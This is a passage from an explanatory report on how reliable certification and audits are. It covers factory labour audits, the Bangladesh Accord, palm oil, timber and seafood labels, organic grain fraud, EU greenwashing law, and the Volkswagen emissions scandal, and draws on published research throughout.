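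Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021), an investigation based on workers' accounts, suggests that some of these tricks are routine. At almost all the sites it investigated in India and Myanmar, workers said adolescents hid on the premises or stayed away on managers' orders during audits. At some factories in Malaysia, recruiters or employers tried to conceal the fees migrant workers had paid to get their jobs. Transparentem chose which sites to investigate, so its findings don't show how common deception is across the industry.

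Sending more auditors of the same kind may not help. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Figleaf for Fashion* describes a case in which more than 25 audits in 2015 missed abuses that a labour rights organisation found a year later, including forced overtime and the firing of pregnant workers. One of the auditing firms was SGS, which now owns the Digital Trust Label.

### Which auditors find more

Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by the large company whose checklist they describe. The average audit found 6.5 violations. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories could not distort the results. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it is less likely to have sent its better auditors to the worse factories.

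| Difference in the audit team | Change in violations found |
|---|---|
| One member had audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| The best-trained member had taken one more course in auditing skills | +0.1 |
| All women instead of all men | +0.35 |
| Women and men instead of all men | +0.4 |

Teams with longer-serving members also found more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. A graduate degree made no clear difference. Auditors told the researchers that most factory workers were women and spoke more openly to other women, which may explain the effect of having women on the team.

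Most of these effects are small, but they add up. The study estimates that an all-male team with a returning member, paid by the supplier, would find about 18% fewer violations than a mixed team of newcomers paid by the buyer. A scheme owner could avoid much of that loss at little cost by changing who goes on each visit. None of the auditing-company managers the researchers interviewed said they considered gender when choosing teams, and few worried about sending the same people back.

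The study counts the violations that auditors recorded, and nobody repeated their inspections as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. It can therefore show that some teams report more violations than others, but not how many all of them miss. It also counts a missing first-aid kit and a locked exit as one violation each.

Familiarity had a larger effect in a later study. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, analysed 11,099 audits for one large clothing and household goods retailer with Short and Toffel. A lead auditor who had also led the previous audit found between 1.1 and 2.5 fewer new violations than a different auditor from the same firm. An auditor from a different firm found a further 1.1 to 1.6. These differences are large, since the average was between four and five. One reason may be that the study counts only new violations,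 which an auditor who looks in the same places again is likely to miss.

In the same study, the retailer's own employees found more violations than outside auditors did, about two more per audit when Palmarozzo compared similar factories. This runs against the usual advice to prefer independent auditors. Her explanation is that outside auditors have less reason to cover up for the factory but more temptation to cut corners, because the retailer cannot easily monitor them. They found more violations in countries where the retailer's employees also did some of the audits, perhaps because those employees could check their work. This retailer paid for all the audits and seems to have wanted the truth. A company that wants only a good report would hardly get the same benefit from using its own staff, and the public would have less reason to believe their findings.

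### Announced and unannounced visits

If factories hide violations before announced audits, unannounced audits should find more, and they do, but not many more. In the 2016 study, unannounced audits found only 0.2 more violations than announced ones, and this difference could be due to chance. It became larger and statistically significant when the researchers left out each factory's first audit, some of which may have been trial inspections before a buyer placed orders. Palmarozzo found between 0.5 and 1.0 more new violations in unannounced audits, an increase of roughly 12 to 23%.

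Neither study is an experiment, because buyers usually decide which factories get a surprise visit. Surprise visits also prevent only some kinds of deception. They stop a factory from sending its youngest workers home before the auditor arrives, but not from keeping false books all year or coaching its workers every month.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2020), in *Improving working conditions in global supply chains*, found that suppliers improved more after announced audits than after unannounced ones, especially if the auditors were highly trained. A manager who gets notice may see the auditor as an adviser and cooperate. But the improvement appeared in health and safety, not in child labour, and it was measured by later audits, so a factory could have appeared to improve by hiding violations better. The case for unannounced audits is stronger for a certification label, because its main purpose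 is to give the public accurate information. A scheme could still announce the first audit, when the applicant needs to learn what to fix, and leave the surveillance audits unannounced.

### What workers can add

Workers know which doors the managers lock on ordinary days. They are better placed than an auditor to report some abuses that leave little physical trace, such as threats against people who try to form a union. In *Corporate Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights*, Anner used data from the Fair Labor Association, which monitors brands' suppliers. Breaches of the freedom to organise made up 5% of the violations its monitors detected, but a third of those that workers or their representatives alleged when they could voice concerns. Short and colleagues left this freedom out of their count because auditors in different countries interpreted it differently.

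The true share could lie between the two figures or outside them. Auditors find what is visible, people who complain are not a random sample of workers, and union representatives have a particular interest in the right to organise. Allegations need checking like any other evidence, but an auditor who relies on interviews inside the factory, with workers the manager has coached and can dismiss, is likely to hear about too few problems. Interviews away from the factory and a complaints channel that the employer does not control would help.

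The number of complaints is also a poor measure of conditions, because it may rise when a factory becomes more dangerous or when workers become less afraid to complain.

### The Bangladesh Accord

After Rana Plaza, brands came under pressure to do more than order further audits. In 2013 many signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. IndustriALL's *Global brands pull together on Bangladesh safety deal* reports that two labour rights groups signed as witnesses and that the parties wanted inspectors in the factories as quickly as possible.

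The Accord was a contract that worked roughly as follows. Independent engineers inspected each factory's structure, wiring and fire safety. The Accord published their reports with a list of repairs and a deadline for each. The brands had to help make the repairs affordable. If a factory refused to make the repairs, every brand in the agreement had to stop buying from it. If a brand broke its own promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration.

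In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands. Both settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. When the first agreement ended in 2018, the Accord counted about 85% of the hazards from its first inspections as repaired. That is the Accord's figure for its own work, but outsiders could see from the published reports where to check it.

Several American retailers refused to sign. Boudreau, in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, attributes this to the role of the unions and the arbitration clause. The retailers helped form a rival group, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose 29 members bought from 600 to 700 factories. The Alliance also audited buildings and required repairs, and it suspended 179 factories from all its members' supply chains before it closed at the end of 2018.

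### The agreement in 2026 and its critics

The Accord's successor, the International Accord, announced in September 2026 that 300 brands had signed, the most so far (International Accord, 2026). They buy from more than 2,000 factories with over 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan. The announcement gives no figure for repairs. According to IndustriALL's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord* (2023), the current agreement took effect in November 2023 for three years and then renews automatically, without new negotiations.

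Pakistan got its own programme in January 2023, more than ten years after the Karachi fire. The International Accord's *Brands and Trade Unions Extend Pakistan Accord for Continued Worker Safety Improvements* (2026) reports that more than 100 brands have signed again and the programme will continue until the end of 2029. Four brands that buy from Pakistan, including Hugo Boss and LPP, do not intend to sign, according to IndustriALL (2026). A binding agreement applies only to the companies that join it, a weakness it shares with voluntary labels.

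Supporters of the local industry object for other reasons. Naqvi (2026), in *Who Controls Pakistan’s Factories?*, argues that Pakistan must balance international safety standards against national oversight, industrial sovereignty and the competitiveness of its exports. The concerns about oversight and sovereignty have some force. A foundation in the Netherlands runs the agreement, and its decisions can cost a Pakistani factory many of its customers at once. Manufacturers made a similar complaint about Energy Star, whose penalties they could challenge only in court. But national oversight had not protected the workers at Ali Enterprises, which exported jeans without being legally registered. The concern about competitiveness is harder to judge. A factory that avoids paying for repairs can charge less, at least until something goes wrong.

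### Many changes at once

The Accord probably made factories much safer, but nobody can credit its success to a single feature. It replaced general auditors with engineers, added structural safety to the criteria, and introduced public reports, deadlines, help with repair costs, a shared threat to withdraw orders, union involvement and legal liability for brands. Conditions outside the Accord also changed, as the Bangladeshi government strengthened its labour law in July 2013 and Western governments withdrew trade benefits from the country.

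The Alliance also inspected and suspended factories, but it did not make its members answerable to unions. Comparing it with the Accord would not isolate the effect of that difference, because factories were not randomly assigned to the two programmes and the programmes coordinated their work.

Other evidence suggests that the threat to orders mattered. Boudreau cites a study of Gap's suppliers by Amengual and Distelhorst, who found that a failing audit grade improved compliance if it came with a threat of fewer orders. Palmarozzo found that factories were more likely to correct violations if they sold a larger share of their output to the buyer that audited them, and if that buyer had more alternative suppliers. A joint agreement may therefore work better than separate audits, because a factory can survive losing one small customer but probably not all its large ones.

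### A trial of safety committees

Boudreau ran an experiment on one part of such a programme. Since 2013, Bangladeshi law has required factories with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers, which must meet and assess risks at least once a quarter. Factory owners had resisted the law because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining, and the government did little to enforce it. Many committees existed mainly on paper, a clear case of decoupling.

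The Alliance agreed to enforce the law first at a randomly chosen half of a group of suppliers. The trial covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. The programme started at once in 41 factories, and the other 43 had to wait. At each of the 41, the Alliance trained two workers and two managers for two days and approved a plan of action. For the next six months, each factory's committee had to send evidence of each required activity within two or three days. The Alliance checked this evidence by phone, email and visits, and factories that repeatedly failed to send it risked suspension.

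Boudreau's own team, not the Alliance's auditors, visited the factories to collect most of the results, which are outcome data of a kind that most labelling schemes lack. About five months after the first visit, compliance with the law was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the factories with the programme, mainly because their committees met more often and carried out more risk assessments. An index of safety conditions and awareness was 0.16 standard deviations higher. These improvements are small, but the comparison factories were also under the Alliance's ordinary supervision, so the trial measures only the effect of the extra enforcement.

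Stronger committees reduced the share of workers who visited the factory's clinic by about 15%. But injuries in the official registers rose slightly, because workers reported more minor ones. An auditor who looked only at the registers would have concluded that the programme had made these factories more dangerous.

Boudreau found no sign that wages, employment or productivity fell. This partly eases the worry about competitiveness, although a committee costs far less than new fire doors. After about ten months, the gain in compliance remained, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant. No worker died in an accident at any of the 84 factories during the trial, which was too small to show whether committees prevent deaths.

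The gains came mostly from factories that were already well managed. Badly managed factories faced the same threat of losing orders but did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Some of these factories may have been willing to run an effective committee but not known how. If so, practical advice might have helped them, but a heavier penalty would not have.

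## Palm oil, timber and seafood: labels checked against satellite images and DNA

Researchers have used satellite images of forests and DNA tests of fish to check labels without relying on auditors' files. Both are easier to check than factory safety, since Boudreau had to send a team into Bangladeshi factories to learn whether safety committees helped. Yearly satellite data on Indonesia's forests start in 2001, eight years before the first palm oil plantation there got a sustainability certificate, and managers cannot prepare a plantation for a satellite as they might for an auditor's visit. For fish, a laboratory can identify a fillet's species from its DNA.

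### Why the obvious comparison misleads

The simplest test of a forest label is to compare forest loss on certified and uncertified land. This comparison can mislead, because the owners who seek a certificate may be those with little forest left to clear.

In a hypothetical example, 100 plantations are certified and 100 are not. Some are old and already mostly planted with palms, and others are new and still have a lot of forest. An uncertified old plantation clears 10 hectares of forest a year and an uncertified new one clears 100. Certification reduces clearing by a fifth on both kinds.

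| | Old plantations | Cleared by each (hectares) | New plantations | Cleared by each (hectares) | Average cleared (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 90 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 15.2 |
| Uncertified | 20 | 10 | 80 | 100 | 82 |

On average, certified plantations clear 81% less forest than uncertified ones, but certification itself reduces clearing by only 20%. The rest of the gap exists because the two groups have different mixes of old and new plantations.

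Matching corrects for this by pairing each certified plantation with an uncertified one of the same kind, using some uncertified plantations more than once if necessary. The comparison group then has 90 old plantations and 10 new ones, and its average is:

(90 × 10 + 10 × 100) / 100 = 19 hectares

The certified average of 15.2 is 20% below 19, which is the true effect.

Matching can correct only for measured differences. A manager who cares about forests may both seek a certificate and clear less land, and no dataset records how much managers care. Researchers therefore often add a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change on matched uncertified land from the change on certified land. This removes any difference between the two groups that stays constant over time. The method assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without certification. Researchers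 can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the trends were parallel before certification.

### Palm oil in Indonesia

The main palm oil label covers about a fifth of world production. It belongs to the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), whose members include growers, traders and campaign groups. For years the RSPO's criteria allowed some deforestation. From November 2005 growers could not clear primary forest, or land of "high conservation value", for new plantings, but they could clear other forest that loggers had damaged. The criteria also banned extensive planting on peat, a waterlogged soil that releases carbon when growers drain it.

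Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, assembled the boundaries of 2,331 Indonesian plantations, of which 163 were certified or about to be. In 2000, forest covered 12% of the certified plantations' land and 36% of the uncertified plantations'. Companies with several plantations typically certified the oldest first.

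The researchers estimated each plantation's likelihood of certification from its characteristics, and matched certified plantations with uncertified ones in the same region that had a similar likelihood. They used satellite data from 2001 to 2015 to compare how forest loss changed in the two groups. Certified plantations lost 6.6% of their forest a year after certification began. They would have lost an estimated 9.8% a year without it, so certification reduced deforestation by about a third.

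Certification saved little forest because certified plantations had little left. Carlson and colleagues estimate that it saved 21 square kilometres by 2015, while certified plantations still lost 91. Indonesia's palm oil plantations had about 38,000 square kilometres of forest left in total, and less than 1% of it was on certified land.

Certification reduced deforestation by 40% in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, but had no statistically significant effect in Sumatra, where certified plantations had even less forest to lose. The main estimate counts only land with more than 90% tree cover as forest. When the researchers also counted land with thinner cover, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

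The researchers found no effect of certification on the clearing of peat forest, though their sample was small enough that they could have missed one. Certified plantations had far fewer fires than uncertified ones after 2009, but the researchers rejected the claim that certification had caused the gap, because it had opened several years before the plantations were certified.

Companies may also have cleared forest early because they knew that certification would restrict them later. About 97% of the forest loss on certified plantations between 2000 and 2015 came before the companies announced that they would seek a certificate. The main analysis matched plantations on their deforestation up to 2008, which treats heavy early clearing as a trait of the plantations that sought certificates. When the researchers matched only on deforestation up to 2003, before the RSPO existed, plantations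 later certified had cleared 36% more than their matches four to eight years before certification. With this matching, the estimated reduction in deforestation after certification fell from 33% to 20% and could have been due to chance. Companies could also have cleared early for a practical reason, because a plantation needs a working mill to be certified and a mill needs enough planted land to supply it. But if they were rushing to clear forest before the rules applied, the 33% estimate overstates the label's effect.

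The study could not check whether growers kept the RSPO's criteria, because the RSPO did not make them publish maps of the areas they had promised to protect. The 91 square kilometres may include both forest that growers were allowed to clear and forest they had promised to protect. Publishing the maps would be a cheap way to improve the scheme, because anyone with access to satellite images could then look for violations.

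### True claims that change little

A label can be useful to a buyer even if it has not changed how anyone behaves. Certified palm oil came from plantations with less recent deforestation, mostly because such plantations were more likely to join. The label is therefore of some use to a shopper who wants oil from land with little recent clearing, but of much less use to one who wants to prevent deforestation.

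Later research gives that second shopper more reason for doubt. Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia’s palm oil sector*, review the studies of RSPO certification and conclude that it reduced deforestation, but mainly on plantations with little forest left. One of those studies found that extra clearing on other land, which the government does not class as state forest, offset the reduction. Economists call this leakage, and studies that cover only certified plantations will miss it.

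The RSPO added strong rules against deforestation in late 2018. By then many palm oil companies had separately pledged not to produce or buy oil from newly cleared land. Stigler and colleagues tested whether these pledges worked. Pledges differ from certification labels, but both raise the questions of whether companies keep their promise and whether it makes any difference.

The researchers linked plantations to the companies that owned the mills they supplied, and compared deforestation before the pledges with deforestation once companies had put them into practice:

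| Owner of the mill | Forest cleared per year, 2001–2012 | Forest cleared per year, 2018–2020 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had made a pledge (328 plantations) | 7.10% | 0.48% | −6.6 |
| Had made no pledge (164 plantations) | 7.12% | 0.62% | −6.5 |

Companies with pledges had largely kept them. Deforestation fell by 93% where the pledges applied, but it fell almost as much where no company had made one. The difference between the two changes is about 0.1 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

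Stigler and colleagues suggest several reasons why everyone cleared less forest. By 2012 forest covered only about a tenth of the land in both groups, palm oil prices were low between 2018 and 2020, and the government had restricted new plantations. The pledges might matter more if prices rose again. The pledges may also have influenced growers they didn't formally cover. A refining company bought from an average of 138 mills a year, and a link between a refiner and a mill had a 47% chance of lasting into the next year. A grower without a pledge might therefore avoid clearing forest so as not to lose future buyers, in which case the study underestimates the pledges' effect.

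Applying Edelman's test for the TRUSTe seal leads to a similar conclusion here. If companies with and without a pledge behave almost identically, buyers learn almost nothing about deforestation from the pledge, even though the companies that made it keep it.

### Timber in Mexico and Borneo

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) owns the best-known label for wood and paper. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), in *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*, studied the label's effect in Mexico with the same combination of matching and difference-in-differences. They had data on deforestation, certificates and logging permits for individual forest management units, and on each unit's terrain and social conditions. They found no evidence that certification reduced deforestation.

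*Does Forest Certification in Developing Countries Have Environmental Benefits?* (2014) counts 1,162 requests for correction that auditors in Mexico made after inspecting 35 certified forests, or about 33 per forest. A request could concern a forest manager's procedures as well as conditions on the ground, so the total is evidence that auditors looked for problems but not that more trees survived.

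Results from Borneo were better. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, compared villages near certified and uncertified logging areas in Kalimantan. They estimate that between 2000 and 2008 certification lowered total deforestation by 5 percentage points and made air pollution 31% less common. It had no clear effect on fires, and it increased "perforation", the opening of gaps inside intact forest, by 4 square kilometres on average.

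Both findings may be right. A label can prevent deforestation only where owners would otherwise have cleared the forest, and that risk varies greatly from place to place. Carlson and colleagues report that earlier studies of logging, timber plantations and coffee also had mixed results, with some finding that certification reduced deforestation by 2 to 25% and others finding no effect.

Deforestation is also only a partial test of a timber label. The FSC certifies managed forests, where loggers may cut some trees as long as the forest remains. Its criteria also cover workers' rights and the treatment of local communities, which satellite images of tree cover don't show. The Mexican result is therefore evidence against one benefit that buyers probably expect, but it doesn't show whether certified loggers treated their workers better.

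### Is the fish what the packet claims?

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) owns a label for seafood from sustainable fisheries. Barendse, Roel and colleagues (2019), in *DNA barcoding validates species labelling of certified seafood*, tested whether products with the label contained the species named on the packet or menu. They collected 1,463 products between 2009 and 2016 and identified the species in 1,402 of them, which came from 18 countries. Thirteen products, or 0.9%, contained a different species.

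DNA tests cannot show whether a substitution was deliberate, so the MSC asked each company in the supply chain for its records. In two cases, somebody had apparently replaced certified fish with uncertified fish on purpose, and the companies' certificates were suspended. In most of the others, the substitute was also a certified species, which left little financial motive for fraud. Two cases seem to have begun on the boat, where crews confused similar fish, a mistake that is hard to avoid entirely.

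For seafood in general, Barendse and colleagues cite a review of 51 publications, covering about 4,500 tests, in which 30% of products were not the species claimed. Mitchell, Rothbart and colleagues (2019), in *Could do better!*, put the worldwide rate at 5 to 30%. Part of the uncertainty comes from naming rules. Luque and Donlan (2019) point out that American sellers could legally call more than 60 species rockfish or grouper, so even a legal name may not identify the species.

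The gap between 1% and 30% is large, but nobody matched the certified products with similar uncertified ones, the way Carlson and colleagues matched plantations. Many of the certified samples were packaged white fish such as pollock, and tuna was under-represented because canning damages its DNA. Studies of seafood fraud may concentrate on restaurants and expensive species, where substitution is more tempting. The MSC paid for the study, employed five of its seven authors and had its own staff collect the samples, although two outside laboratories took part in the testing.

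Even if all 61 products that the laboratories could not identify were mislabelled, the mislabelling rate would be 74 out of 1,463, or about 5%, which is at the bottom of the range for seafood in general.

The MSC label promises more than the correct species. The MSC certifies particular fisheries, and one cod fishery may be well managed while another is overfished. If a trader sells cod from the overfished fishery as cod from the well-managed one, the fish will still pass a DNA test for species. Barendse and colleagues acknowledged this gap and were testing chemical and genetic methods that might show where a fish came from.

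Even perfect proof of origin would not show that the certified fishery did less harm than others. To test that, a researcher would need to measure fish stocks and damage to other sea life, and compare certified fisheries with similar uncertified ones. The palm oil studies, by contrast, measured what happened on certified land, but not whether the oil in a particular bottle came from it. Under one of the RSPO's supply chain models, companies may mix certified and uncertified oil, as long as they sell no more oil as certified than they bought as certified. A buyer may then support certified growers without getting any of their oil.

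### Traceability and the organic grain fraud

Traceability is the ability to follow a product back through every business that handled it. The MSC requires each certified business in the chain to identify certified seafood and keep it separate from other seafood, and independent auditors check the system. *What's on your plate*, an article in The Conversation by the researchers who did the DNA study, says the system covered more than 4,000 businesses at over 44,000 locations.

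The businesses need such a system because certified goods often cost more and look the same as ordinary ones. Organic grain is especially hard to tell from ordinary grain. A DNA test can detect genetically modified maize, which organic rules forbid, but it can't show whether a farmer grew unmodified maize with synthetic fertiliser.

Between 2010 and 2017, customers paid more than $142 million for grain that Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, and his associates sold as organic. Most of it was not. Farmers fed much of the grain to livestock and, thinking they were following the rules, sold meat as organic when it did not qualify. In 2019 a federal judge sentenced Constant to just over ten years in prison.

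Constant had certified organic fields, so he could show genuine certificates. An inspector who visited only those fields might find nothing wrong. A better check is a mass-balance audit, in which auditors compare the amount a farm sells with the amount its fields can produce. A farm that harvests 8 tonnes from each of its 1,000 hectares of organic maize can sell 8,000 tonnes of its own crop. If its invoices add up to 30,000 tonnes, at least 22,000 must have come from somewhere else. In a trace-back audit, auditors follow one shipment's paperwork back to the field.

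Since March 2024, a stricter federal rule, Strengthening Organic Enforcement, has required certifiers to include both kinds of check in their annual inspections. Certifiers must also make unannounced inspections of at least 5% of the businesses they certify each year. Many brokers and traders that previously didn't need certification now do, and every organic shipment into the United States needs an electronic import certificate. These measures address the kind of fraud Constant committed much better than another inspection of his fields would. They do not test whether organic farming has the environmental benefits buyers expect.

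### The European law on sustainability labels

Since 27 September 2026, the European Union's Directive 2024/825 has allowed traders to show consumers only sustainability labels that are set up by public authorities or backed by an independently monitored certification scheme. It lists violations as unfair in all circumstances, so an authority does not have to prove that a particular label misled anyone.

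The European Union also requires the monitor to follow an objective procedure and meet recognised standards for competence and independence, such as ISO/IEC 17065. The scheme must publish its terms, including its procedures for suspending or withdrawing the label. Before displaying the label, the trader should check that these terms meet the directive's conditions.

An older European rule, which may matter as much, already banned traders from claiming a body's approval without complying with the terms of that approval. A company that displays a label while breaking its criteria may therefore be breaking the law, even if the scheme owner has not noticed.

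The directive would ban a label like the early TRUSTe seal if it covered environmental or social matters. But the directive's definition of a certification scheme lets the label holder pay the monitor and does not require unannounced visits, a public list of withdrawn labels or outcome data. A palm oil scheme could meet every condition and still shift deforestation to neighbouring land.

The law is also limited to dealings between businesses and consumers, according to Travalyst's *Vedder ECGT Guidance Document* (2024), legal guidance for scheme owners. It does not apply when a palm oil mill shows its certificate to a refinery, or when a software company advertises a label for fair AI only to hospitals. Gros (2026), in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, writes that companies may no longer make unfounded green claims but have no clear way to prove that a claim is true.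 A companion law that would have set rules for such proof stalled in 2025.

### The first months of enforcement

The earliest disputes were about old stock. According to the German lawyer Pfitzer's *EMPCO-Altbestände* (2026), the European Commission considers that the directive applies to goods made or delivered before the deadline, and that companies can cover a forbidden claim with a sticker. Days before the rules took effect, Germany still had no grace period for such goods, though an exception for packaging was under discussion. Austria allowed goods already produced to keep their green claims for three years. The environmental groups Greenpeace and ÖKOBÜRO complained to the Commission that this broke European law, according to Greenpeace's *EmpCo* (2026).

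Private groups may do much of the enforcement in Germany, where they can take companies to court. One of them, Deutsche Umwelthilfe, said in *DUH begrüßt neue EU-Richtlinie EmpCo gegen Greenwashing* that it would continue to spot-check companies and products and take legal action over violations.

France was already inspecting labels before the directive, under its general rules on misleading practices. Inspectors look, for example, for companies that still use a label after leaving the scheme or that advertise a certificate without meeting its conditions, according to Alice Chonik of the French consumer protection authority, quoted in the cosmetics trade publication CosmeticOBS. Inspectors can often establish the first from a membership list, but for the second they need evidence of what the company does.

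## Car emissions: passing the test without meeting the standard on the road

European carmakers knew every step of the laboratory test that produced their cars' official emission figures, unlike plantation managers, whose land satellites can photograph without warning. Some carmakers tuned their cars for the test, and Volkswagen installed software to cheat on it.

### From prototype to showroom

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union, a national authority must certify that a prototype meets more than 70 technical, safety and environmental requirements. This certificate, called type approval, is valid in every member state. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) describes the system. The authority acts as certifier, and testing bodies called technical services act as auditors, often working on the carmaker's own premises.

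In the emissions test, a driver runs the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. Every model must meet a limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage health. For new diesel cars, the limit was 180 milligrams per kilometre from 2011 and 80 from September 2015. The carbon dioxide target applies to the average for all the new cars a company sells rather than to each model, and was 130 grams per kilometre for 2015.

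A car's carbon dioxide emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns, so the same test also gives its official fuel consumption. Dealers must display this in the showroom and in advertisements. The figure measures how a prototype performed in a laboratory, which may differ a good deal from how the car performs on the road.

### Legal tricks and illegal software

Until 2017 the laboratory test was the New European Driving Cycle, which dated from 1990. It lasted 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres per hour. The rules left many details open, and some carmakers adjusted the brakes, chose favourable tyres or disconnected the alternator so that the engine had less work. The resulting figure was a poor forecast of fuel use on the road.

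Volkswagen's software detected the laboratory test and turned on the full exhaust controls, then switched them off on the road. Engineers call such software a defeat device, and European law had banned it since 2007.

The line between the two is less clear than the Volkswagen case suggests. A carmaker could lawfully reduce exhaust cleaning in some conditions, for instance to protect the engine, and until May 2016 it did not have to tell the authority when its software did so. A later European Parliament inquiry concluded that most carmakers had used defeat devices.

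### How the fraud came to light

The European Commission's research centre reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. The gap did not prove fraud, because faster driving and legal ways of lowering laboratory results could also cause it.

The proof came from the United States, where researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on public roads with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagens had emitted many times the American limit. They did the work for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group that Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* credits with helping to uncover the scandal. When California's regulator and the EPA asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and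 recalled cars for a software update, but California found that the updated cars still emitted too much. The two regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's next diesel models without a proper explanation, and in early September 2015 the company admitted the deception to them.

EPA made the accusation public later that month. Volkswagen then acknowledged that 11 million cars worldwide had the software. About 8.5 million of them were in Europe, according to *Type Approval Authorities' EMIS hearings* (2016), a briefing by the campaign group Transport & Environment.

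### Why European authorities had not found it

European authorities could have made the same measurements, since the Commission's own researchers had used portable instruments by 2011. After the scandal, authorities in eight countries retested diesel cars on the road. Almost all the recent models exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides, some by more than ten times.

The law had not required such tests. T&E followed the parliamentary hearings of the German, Italian, Dutch and Luxembourg authorities, and concluded that none of these authorities had looked beyond the approval test or enforced the ban on defeat devices. T&E campaigns for stricter rules, but Parliament's inquiry also found that authorities and technical services did only the minimum. Carmakers could choose their technical service, and most tests took place in the carmakers' own laboratories, where they could practise as often as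 they liked before the official run.

Money probably discouraged the authorities and the technical services from doing more, because fees from carmakers were a significant source of income for both. An approval from any member state allows a model to be sold across the European market, so a carmaker that found one authority too inquisitive could take its next model to another. The European Court of Auditors reports that Luxembourg's authority must now recheck about as many models each year as France's, a number that depends on how many models each has approved. Luxembourg has no large car industry, so its authority evidently attracts business from abroad. That does not prove it was lenient, but public authorities that compete for applicants have much the same conflict of interest as the private auditors in Gujarat.

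The American system relied even more on carmakers for the initial approval tests, which they ran without an outside witness before sending in the results. But EPA repeated about 15% of the tests, choosing some at random and others by risk. It also tested cars after sale and could impose large penalties. Repeating the measurements elsewhere seems to have mattered more than having a witness in the laboratory.

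### A growing gap in fuel use

The official figures for fuel use became less accurate every year, mostly without any need for illegal software. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, an ICCT report, define the gap as the amount by which real emissions exceed official ones:

gap = (real emissions − official emissions) / official emissions

Fuel records that German drivers keep on a website called Spritmonitor show that real fuel consumption exceeded official figures by 4% for cars first registered in 2001 and by about 37% for those registered in 2016. In an earlier ICCT estimate, average official emissions fell from 170 to 118 grams per kilometre between 2001 and 2016, but real emissions fell only from 182 to 165, so about two-thirds of the official improvement did not occur on the road.

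The gap's growth suggests that carmakers learned to exploit the test, because a test that was only too lenient would have produced a gap that was large from the start and fairly stable. Carmakers had more reason to exploit the test after the European Union adopted binding carbon dioxide targets in 2009.

The economists Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who benefits when firms game corrective policies?*, found that buyers gain on balance when carmakers exploit the test. A misled buyer may choose the wrong car and spend more on fuel than expected. But exploiting the test is a cheaper way for a company to meet a target than improving its engines, and if competition forces it to pass on the savings, cars cost less. Over a wide range of assumptions in simulations of the European market, the effect on prices was about ten times as large as the harm from bad choices.

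This result concerns buyers. People harmed by climate change gain nothing from a cheaper car that burns as much fuel as before, and governments that tax cars by their official emissions lose revenue. Honest carmakers lose too. The same economists estimate that a target roughly triples what one company gains by exploiting the test when all its rivals are honest, which makes it harder for companies to stay honest.

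Certification labels that rely on complaints, as TRUSTe's did, may therefore miss a false figure that leaves most customers slightly better off, because few of them have a reason to report it.

### A new laboratory test and a test on the road

A new laboratory test, the WLTP, became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. It lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 kilometres at higher speeds and accounts for optional equipment. In ICCT's studies of drivers' records, the gap between test and on-road figures dropped to about 8% for cars registered in 2018.

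Carmakers soon had a reason to overstate emissions in the new test rather than understate them. The Commission had proposed to set future targets as percentage cuts from 2021 levels, so a company with high official emissions that year would find later targets easier to meet. In 2018 the Commission looked at 114 newly approved vehicles and found that carmakers had declared carbon dioxide values on average 4.5% higher than the measured ones, and in one case 15% higher. It responded by basing the starting point on measured values.

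The European Union added a test that measures nitrogen oxide emissions on public roads with portable instruments. The limit for diesel cars was at first 168 milligrams per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. It was later lowered to 114.4, or 1.43 times the laboratory limit. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on sale in Germany had passed the road test at the 168-milligram limit. Earlier diesel cars approved to the same laboratory limit had averaged around 450 milligrams per kilometre on the road, and the generation before them around 800. Carmakers achieved the reduction mainly by fitting better exhaust-cleaning equipment, without which the cars could not have passed.

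This is the clearest improvement in the case, but the road test does not cover aggressive driving or temperatures below −7°C, so a carmaker could tune a car to be clean only under the conditions tested. The European Court of Auditors notes that testing cars outside the official conditions may reduce this risk, though it does not recommend a particular remedy.

### Checks on cars already in use

Approval authorities must now test some of the cars they approved, once customers have driven them. Each member state must also check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations, with a minimum of five, and test a fifth of these for emissions. In the Netherlands this meant emissions tests on three cars a year. The Commission's research centre planned to test another 40 to 50 models annually, about as many as the EPA had tested in a typical year before the scandal. These checks resemble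 the tests of Energy Star products bought in shops, but testing used cars also shows whether their exhaust controls still work.

The law also lets recognised outside groups test cars, but portable instruments cost around €80,000. Cheaper roadside sensors are less precise, though usually accurate enough to identify the worst cars for a proper test.

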